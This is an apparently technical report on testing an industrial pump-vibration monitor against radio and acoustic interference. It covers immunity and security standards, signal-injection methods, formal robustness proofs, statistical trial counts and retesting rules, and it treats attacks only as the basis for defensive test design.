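Electronic devices also have to work near radios and motor drives. IEC 61000-4-3 describes the usual radio-wave test. The laboratory places the device in a shielded room and exposes it to a field of fixed strength, which for industrial equipment is typically 10 volts per metre from 80 MHz to 1 GHz. It raises the frequency in steps of at most 1%, or about 250 steps over this range, and repeats the sweep from several sides.

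Each step lasts at least half a second, or longer if the device needs more time to respond. The in-sensor bearing classifier of Garavagno and colleagues takes 625 milliseconds per result, so it would need longer steps. During the test, the strength of the radio wave rises and falls 1,000 times a second to imitate a radio transmission. This can reveal circuits that turn these variations into a false signal.

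Pass criterion A requires the device to keep working as intended throughout the test. Criterion B allows a temporary disturbance if the device recovers by itself, and criterion C allows one that a person has to clear. Industrial equipment normally has to meet criterion A for radio fields, but the manufacturer specifies how much error is allowed. For example, a thermometer whose specification allows an error of 2 degrees during the test would pass even if its reading rose falsely by 1.9 degrees.

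The test is a sensible check for ordinary interference, but an attacker is not bound by its settings. Field strength is the simplest difference. For a transmitter with power P in watts that radiates equally in all directions, the field at a distance of d metres is about

E = √(30P) / d

A 5-watt handheld radio therefore produces 10 volts per metre at about 1.2 metres. At 10 centimetres the formula gives about 120 volts per metre, though it is only a rough guide that close to the antenna. A device can pass the test and still give false readings when a transmitter is that close.

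The test's fixed modulation can also hide a weakness. Suppose the pump monitor's amplifier turns the test signal into a false vibration at 1,000 Hz, a frequency that has little effect on the model's output. The label stays the same and the monitor passes. An attacker could instead modulate the signal at 100 Hz, creating a false vibration of similar strength in a frequency band that does affect the output.

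The choice of test object can also hide a failure. If the laboratory mounts the monitor on a healthy motor and the label remains "healthy", the test does not show whether interference could conceal a worn bearing. The laboratory also follows a fixed sweep, whereas an attacker with a copy of the device can watch its output and refine the interference that works. The test does not cover sound.

Jiang and colleagues call it a myth that a successful attack means the manufacturer did poor electromagnetic design. They argue that electromagnetic design balances protection against cost, size, performance and regulation, so some parts of a circuit are less protected than others, and attackers look for those parts. The push for lower power consumption makes protection harder, because weaker interference can disturb circuits that run at lower voltages.

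Their reply is convincing as an account of how engineers work. It would be stronger if experimenters routinely ran each device through its standard immunity test before attacking it, because readers could then distinguish products that fail the test from weaknesses that the test misses.

IEC 61000-4-36 covers intentional interference. It describes sources an attacker might use, including powerful continuous signals and short pulses, and gives methods for deriving test levels from them. This lets a manufacturer base the test on a possible attacker rather than on the ordinary radio environment. The standard grew out of concern about high-power sources that disrupt or damage equipment, so it is a better test of whether the pump monitor survives than of whether a weak, carefully tuned signal can change the label it outputs.

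### Overlaps and gaps with the security rules

The same protection can often satisfy several sets of rules. A second sensor that works on a different physical principle counts as redundancy for functional safety, a consistency check for data quality and a check of meaning for input validation. The safe state in IEC 61508 closely resembles the predetermined output in IEC 62443-4-2, so a designer can meet both requirements by building one safe output for any unexplained reading.

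| Problem | Instrument, safety and immunity rules | Security rules | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor wire | NE 43 failure signal | general error handling | software that discards the signal |
| Forged network value marked "good" | the status code alone does not expose it | authentication of received data | devices without authentication |
| Ordinary radio interference | immunity test | guidance on shielded cables | fields stronger than the test level |
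| Sound that shifts an accelerometer | design rules of IEC 61508, if the device has a safety function | general risk assessment | no common limit or test |
| Injected signal that imitates normal vibration | a different second sensor, if the designer adds one | no explicit duty for most monitors | no required proof that the label stays correct |

Most pump monitors have no safety function, so IEC 61508 does not apply to them. For machines that do have one, the technical specification IEC TS 63074 applies the IEC 62443 security standards to safety-related control systems. Its scope, as published by BSI, covers intentional malicious actions but excludes deliberate hardware changes, such as rewiring, and the design of individual devices. An attack using sound or radio waves does not change the hardware, so the machine builder may have to consider it. However, the specification sets no design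 requirements for the sensor's manufacturer, who could do most to prevent the attack.

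## How sensor-input integrity is tested in a component

A laboratory can test whether a component still gives correct results when its sensor readings are false, but the usual security evaluation does not require this. Evaluators mostly study the manufacturer's documents and look for weaknesses in software and network connections.

### What evaluators look at now

In January 2025, IEC (2025) published IEC TS 62443-6-2, a method for evaluating components against IEC 62443-4-2 that aims at repeatable results. CENELEC's draft amendment would build a more detailed method into the standard itself, in three steps:

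1. The evaluator confirms that the manufacturer used a secure development process, and examines its threat model and risk assessment.
2. For each requirement that applies, the evaluator examines how the manufacturer tested it and what the results were.
3. The evaluator examines the security instructions for users and the tests of the component as a whole.

The evaluator works mainly from the manufacturer's documents and does not have to repeat the tests. For input validation, for example, the evaluator checks that the test reports exist and judges whether the tests were suitable.

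An annex to the draft describes 21 test modules in three grades, and one optional module. Each grade includes the modules of the grades below it. The manufacturer chooses a grade based on its risk assessment, and the evaluator examines that choice.

| Grade | Modules added | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | scans for open ports, known vulnerabilities and default passwords; malformed messages; network overload |
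| 2 | 6 | deeper scans with a login; malformed messages in proprietary protocols |
| 3 | 4 | manual penetration testing; customised malformed messages; overload of applications; analysis of the compiled software |

No module explicitly tests the component with a false but well-formed sensor value. The closest test is fuzzing, which sends malformed or random messages. The draft suggests fuzzing each interface and protocol for eight hours. The component must not crash or restart, but a temporary error is acceptable if it does not reappear in five repeat tests.

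If a fuzzer filled one of the pump monitor's batches with random 16-bit samples, they would look like a vibration of about 9 g. The healthy motor vibrates at 0.3 g, so even a simple range check would reject the batch. If the fuzzer happened to send a believable vibration, the test would probably still not reveal a problem, because the monitor could output the wrong label without crashing. However, the draft requires a specified minimum functionality to survive the test, and a manufacturer could include correct labels in that minimum.

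The manual penetration test in grade 3 is open-ended, so a tester could include sound played from a loudspeaker. However, the framework suggested in the draft comes from OWASP, which is known for web security, and a tester with that background might not think of sound.

The threat model is a more reliable way to get sensor inputs tested. If the manufacturer lists false physical signals as a threat and adds a second sensor against them, it has to test that countermeasure, and the evaluator examines the test. If the threat model omits such signals, an evaluator who knows about sensors can object, but one who specialises in networks may not notice the omission.

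CIP, the industrial Linux project, had no input-validation test of its own and relied on network fuzzing by the testing company Bureau Veritas. *CIP IEC-62443-4-2 SVV-3 testing* (Kumar, 2026) reports that Bureau Veritas also carried out vulnerability tests.

### ISASecure and its high-criticality scheme

ISASecure, a subsidiary of the International Society of Automation (ISA), certifies components against the same standard. Its *IEC 62443 CSA Certification* lists four parts of the assessment: the development process, the documents from that process, the security functions and vulnerability testing. The *CSA-100 Certification scheme* (2019) records that ISASecure dropped the separate communication robustness test from the scheme.

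ISASecure's *Baseline document versions and errata for CSA 1.0.0 specifications* (2025) requires the certifier to carry out the vulnerability tests. Some security functions also need an independent test, for which the assessor may use the manufacturer's tools but must witness the test and is responsible for its quality. A laboratory without vibration equipment could therefore test a pump monitor on the manufacturer's rig. To find out whether a certificate covers sensor inputs, a customer has to buy the detailed test specification from ISASecure or ask the laboratory.

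*IEC 62443-4-2, the need to secure components*, an undated article from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports that laboratories had certified components at security levels 1 and 2 but not at higher levels. This may have changed since.

On 20 August 2026, ISA (2026) announced that ISASecure was developing a high-criticality scheme with the US National Security Agency (NSA) for commercial components in US national security systems. Once the scheme is complete and the NSA has accepted it, a certificate will count as evidence for adding a product to the agency's list of compliant products.

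The announcement refers to six additional requirements from NSA's *Operational Technology Assurance Partnership* (2025), none of which concerns sensor inputs. They cover switching off wireless functions, hiding the network name, blanking locked displays, restricting removable media, encrypting data and using approved cryptography.

The NSA's method of looking for gaps helps to explain this. The agency compared IEC 62443-4-2 with 154 relevant controls from a US government catalogue and surveyed recent vulnerabilities in products from eight manufacturers. The most common vulnerabilities were memory errors and missing input validation. A database of software flaws is unlikely to reveal that an accelerometer responds to sound. The NSA also assumes that the site provides physical security, which is reasonable for a military base but less so for an unstaffed pumping station. ISASecure could still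 add sensor tests while it develops the scheme.

### Three places to inject a test signal

A tester can introduce a false reading at three points in the pump monitor.

| Injection point | What the tester changes | What the test exercises | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital data | the numbers after the converter | features, model, checks and outputs | transducer, wiring, amplifier, filter and converter |
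| Electrical terminals | the voltage from the accelerometer | everything from the amplifier onwards | the transducer and interference picked up by its cable |
| Physical quantity | the sensor's motion, with sound or radio waves added | the whole device | the mounting and surroundings in a real plant |

The same disturbance can produce very different results at the three points. For example, a 9,900 Hz sound appears in the monitor's data as a 100 Hz vibration. At the digital level, a tester might add a 100 Hz wave of 0.4 g to the healthy motor's 0.3 g, and the model would receive 0.5 g. At the terminals, the tester would apply a 9,900 Hz signal of 4 millivolts, equivalent to 0.4 g. If the filter weakens this signal tenfold, the reading rises only to about 0.303 g. With real sound, the accelerometer's mass might hardly move, or it might resonate and produce an error much larger than 0.4 g.

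Digital injection is the cheapest method, and a tester can use it to run thousands of altered recordings overnight. But an interface that accepts test data would also accept an attacker's data, so the manufacturer has to lock or remove it before selling the device.

Electrical injection needs a signal source that responds to interference much as the real sensor would. A laboratory generator usually keeps the voltage on the wire steadier than a small sensor does, so interference that would disturb the sensor may have little effect during the test. If the accelerometer and converter share one package, there may be no accessible terminals for injecting the signal.

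To test physical injection, the tester mounts the sensor on a vibrating platform and needs to measure the platform's motion independently, for example with a laser. An ordinary reference accelerometer might respond to the same sound as the sensor under test, and the error would go unnoticed.

A practical approach is to measure the false waveforms that radio waves and sound can produce on the platform, then add those waveforms to thousands of recordings in software. The tester can then repeat the worst cases on the platform to confirm them.

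### Testing with a simulated plant

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real device to a computer that simulates the rest of the plant. The computer supplies the sensor signals, reads the device's outputs and adjusts the simulation accordingly. Unlike recorded signals, these signals change in response to what the device does.

Simulating the pump instead of replaying a recording matters if the monitor can stop the pump. A recording would still show vibration after the stop command. In the simulation, the motor slows down and the vibration fades, which may trigger the check for RMS changes of more than 0.1 g. If it does, the tester would discover that every normal stop causes a false alarm. A similar test could have revealed why the infant incubator's alarm stayed silent.

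A rig can combine all three injection points, for example by sending the motor current as digital data, supplying one sensor's voltage at the terminals, and moving another sensor on a vibrating platform. A rig also allows tests that would destroy real equipment, such as the rapid pump switching that Urbina and colleagues could not try in their water-treatment plant.

The simulation has to include small imperfections. A real accelerometer still shows some noise when the motor stops, so if the simulation outputs exactly zero, the stuck-value check will trigger after 300 identical samples, or 0.03 seconds. Worn bearings are harder to simulate well. If the designer's idea of bearing wear shaped both the model and the simulation, the monitor will probably do better in the test than in a plant. Recordings from bearings that actually wore out are safer to use than simulated wear.

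### Proving that a label stays the same

These tests try individual inputs. The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks also covers formal methods, which can mathematically prove a property for a whole range of inputs. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, covers formal methods, and Part 3 covers statistical methods.

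A small linear model shows how such a proof works. Suppose the pump monitor calculates

score = 10 × RMS + 5 × h − 5

where h is the share of the vibration at high frequencies, and reports "bearing wear" if the score is positive. A worn bearing with an RMS of 0.5 g and h = 0.4 has a score of 2. If each feature can be wrong by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is

10 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.3 − 5 = 0.5

so no combination of errors within these limits can change the label. If the RMS can be wrong by 0.2 g, the lowest score is −0.5 and the guarantee fails.

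Software can calculate the range of possible values in a neural network layer by layer. These ranges often include combinations of values that cannot occur together, so they may become too wide to prove anything. A proof can therefore fail even when no wrong label exists. The proof also has to use the device's arithmetic, because the 8-bit version of a model can give a different label from the full-precision version.

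The limits on the features must be established separately. If a second sensor works correctly, comparing the two sensors' RMS values can keep undetected RMS errors within 0.1 g. This comparison does not limit errors in h, so an attacker might change the frequencies without changing the RMS. The manufacturer would also need to compare the frequency bands before relying on the proof.

### A requirement for the pump monitor

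The following requirement is for a monitor with a second vibration sensor of a different type. All numbers are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to set its own based on the pump and the possible consequences of a missed fault.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Operating range | motor speed of 1,400 to 1,500 revolutions per minute, housing at −10 to 60 °C, true vibration of 0.1 to 2 g |
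| Input integrity | RMS within 0.1 g of the true value, with a delay of at most 1 second |
| Sensor faults | offset of up to 0.5 g, noise of up to 0.4 g, loss of up to 50% of sensitivity, a stuck value, missing data, a sampling clock up to 4% fast or slow; one sensor affected at a time |
| Assumed attacker | has studied a copy and knows all the checks; can bring portable equipment to within 1 metre; cannot open the housing, touch the cables or change the software |
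| Signals to withstand | sound of up to 100 decibels and radio fields of up to 20 volts per metre at the housing, in any form the attacker chooses |
| Missed bearing wear | sensor faults may hide at most 1% of the cases that the monitor recognises with true readings; the attacker's signals may hide none |
| Time to detect | correct label or safe output within 60 seconds of the start of the false reading |
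| Safe output | signed message "no valid measurement"; the pump keeps running and a technician inspects it within 24 hours |
| False alarms | on average at most one unnecessary safe output per monitor in 30 days |
| Log entry | time, failed check, RMS from both sensors, firmware and model versions, one raw batch from each sensor |

The 1% limit applies to cases that the monitor would otherwise recognise. If it recognises 98% of worn bearings when its readings are true, losing 1% of those raises the share it misses from 2% to just under 3%.

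The limit on false alarms is necessary because a monitor that always reported "no valid measurement" would be useless, even though it would never call a worn bearing healthy.

The attacker's distance and the signal limits have to be consistent. A transmitter that radiates equally in all directions needs about 13 watts to produce a field of 20 volts per metre at a distance of one metre. An attacker with a directional antenna would need less power, so a fence that keeps people further away may be part of the protection, and the manual would have to state this.

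One raw batch from each sensor takes 8 KiB, so a megabyte of storage holds about 128 log entries. The monitor should keep the first entry of each incident and only count repetitions. Otherwise an attacker could trigger alarms until the log overwrites the useful data.

The monitor should switch to its safe output whatever the cause, as CIP advises device makers to do in any abnormal condition or attack.

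### The test plan

Each part of the requirement needs a test that the monitor can fail.

| Test | Injection point | Amount of testing | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor faults | digital data | 299 trials for each of the six faults, each with a different worn bearing | no trial still gives "healthy" after 60 seconds |
| Amplifier, filter and converter | electrical terminals | signals inside and above the measuring range, overload, broken wire | RMS within 0.1 g, or safe output within 60 seconds |
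| Deliberate signals | physical quantity, with vibration from a worn bearing | ten working days by testers who know the checks | no permitted signal hides the wear for more than 60 seconds |
| Normal operation | none, on real pumps | ten monitors for nine days, with starts, stops and load changes | no unnecessary safe output |
| Safe output and log | digital data | each check triggered ten times | correct signed message and complete log entry every time |

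The first test has 1,794 trials. At one minute each, they take about 30 hours on one device.

Before these tests, the laboratory should measure how many worn bearings the monitor recognises with true readings, because only those bearings can be used to test whether a fault hides wear.

A mild fault can be more dangerous than a severe one because the checks may not catch it. If a sensor measuring a worn bearing at 0.5 g loses 30% of its sensitivity, it reads 0.35 g. The second sensor still reads 0.5 g, and the difference of 0.15 g triggers the safe output. If the loss is only 18%, the first sensor reads 0.41 g. The difference of 0.09 g is within the limit, so the model has to detect the wear from the weaker signal. The laboratory should therefore draw severities at random from the whole permitted range for the 299 trials, then add separate trials with severities just below the limits of the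 checks.

### What 299 trials can show

If a fault hides bearing wear in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 299, this probability is about 4.95%, so a monitor with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test less than 5% of the time. Therefore, 299 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. With 298 trials, the probability is just over 5%.

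A good monitor can also fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. To reduce this risk, the laboratory can decide in advance to run 473 trials and accept one failure, which supports the same 1% limit.

The original test must not simply be repeated until the monitor passes. A monitor with a true failure rate of 1% would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

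Each fault needs its own 299 trials. If the laboratory divided 300 trials equally between the six faults, each would get 50, and 50 trials without a failure only support a failure rate below about 6% for that fault.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A recording of one worn bearing can supply thousands of batches, but they all share the same bearing, motor and mounting. If a manufacturer has recordings from only 12 worn bearings and the monitor recognises all 12 under a fault, the result supports a claim that the failure rate among bearings is below about 22%. More batches from the same bearings would not lower that figure much. A manufacturer without 299 different bearings should report the weaker result instead of counting batches as if they were separate bearings.

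The result also applies only to conditions sampled in the same way as those tested. Trials at 1,500 revolutions per minute provide no statistical support for conclusions about a motor running at 1,000.

A similar calculation gives the length of the test in normal operation. Ten monitors running for nine days provide 90 days of monitoring. If false alarms occurred independently at a constant average rate of one per 30 days of monitoring, the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. However, monitors at the same site could all react to the same thunderstorm or power dip, so it is better to place them at several sites.

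### Searching for the worst signal

The 299-trial calculation assumes random signals, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the signal. Suppose one in 10,000 permitted signals hides bearing wear. A test with 299 random signals would miss all the harmful ones about 97% of the time. An attacker with a copy of the monitor could search until they found a harmful one, then use it every time.

Testers can rarely try every possible interference signal. An ordinary radio immunity test has roughly 250 frequency steps, and trying 20 kinds of modulation for 60 seconds each at every step would take more than 83 hours. That would cover only one signal strength and one direction, and it would not test interference from sound.

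The testers therefore have to search selectively. They can watch the monitor's internal features as they change the signal, keep the changes that make a worn bearing look healthier, and then confirm the result without internal access. They can also use the model's gradients to find dangerous waveforms, but they must check that sound or radio waves can produce them.

Testers should know the component's checks and try to keep their attacks just below each limit. A check that stops a fixed attack can fail against an attacker who knows the checks, as in the turbofan experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues.

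If testers find a signal that hides the wear, the monitor fails the requirement. Not finding one is weaker evidence that the monitor meets it, and how much weaker depends on how thoroughly they searched. The test report should therefore state how much time and access the testers had, which methods they used, and the largest error they produced without triggering a check. Two monitors might both pass, but one whose reading the testers could lower by only 0.02 g has a larger safety margin than one whose reading they could lower by 0.09 g.

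### Retesting after a change

Test results apply to a particular combination of sensor, firmware and model. A change to one part can affect how the others behave.

If the manufacturer retrains the model, it has to repeat the digital tests and the search for deliberate signals. The measurements of how the sensor responds to sound remain valid, so the testers can reuse the measured waveforms. They should not keep reusing the same 299 bearings. If engineers adjust the model after each failure until all 299 cases pass, those cases have become part of the training process, and results on them no longer estimate how the model will perform on new bearings.

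A new sensor requires physical and electrical tests, even if its data sheet gives the same range and accuracy as the old one, because it may resonate at a different frequency. The manufacturer should also ask its supplier to announce internal changes to a part that keeps the same name.

A firmware update can change the sensor input even if the hardware stays the same. If an update raises the sampling rate from 10,000 to 12,000 Hz, a 9,900 Hz tone appears at 2,100 Hz instead of 100 Hz, where the model may be more sensitive to it. An update that only changes the menu language needs much less testing if engineers can show that the sampling, features, model and checks are unchanged.

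Current evaluation schemes do not reliably enforce these retests. The draft amendment to IEC 62443-4-2 assigns no separate evaluation activity to regular testing and relies instead on the manufacturer's certified or declared development process. Under ISASecure's rules, a certificate remains valid for a product and its updates unless the laboratory withdraws it. If a manufacturer concludes that it cannot fix a serious vulnerability, the laboratory must withdraw the certificate within 90 days of being told.

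Advising users to install a firewall of their choice does not count as a fix under these rules, because the firewall is not part of the product. Advising them to buy a second vibration sensor probably would not count either, for the same reason. But this matters only if the manufacturer or laboratory treats the accelerometer's sensitivity to sound as a vulnerability.

### Checks in service

Tests cannot cover every condition a monitor will encounter in use. The operator can track how often each monitor switches to its safe output and whether the difference between its two sensors' readings is growing. If many monitors at one site report invalid measurements at the same time, a shared disturbance is a more likely cause than a series of worn-out sensors.

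Periodic tests have to include the sensor. A technician could compare the monitor's readings with those of a calibrated handheld vibration meter while the pump is running. Feeding a stored recording into the software would bypass the sensor and repeat the mistake at Texas City, where technicians tested an alarm's switch but not its float.

The test mode also has to end reliably. Otherwise, a test could disable the monitor, just as the unsecured test lever disabled the switch at Buncefield. The pump monitor could mark its output as "check function" during a test and return to normal automatically after ten minutes, in case the technician forgets to switch it back.

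When a plant replaces bearings on a fixed schedule, technicians can check the monitor's labels by inspecting the old bearings for wear that it missed. If 60 randomly selected bearings that the monitor labeled healthy show no significant wear, the share of worn bearings among all those labeled healthy is probably below 5% (at 95% confidence). These bearings ran under the plant's actual operating conditions, which a laboratory can only approximate.
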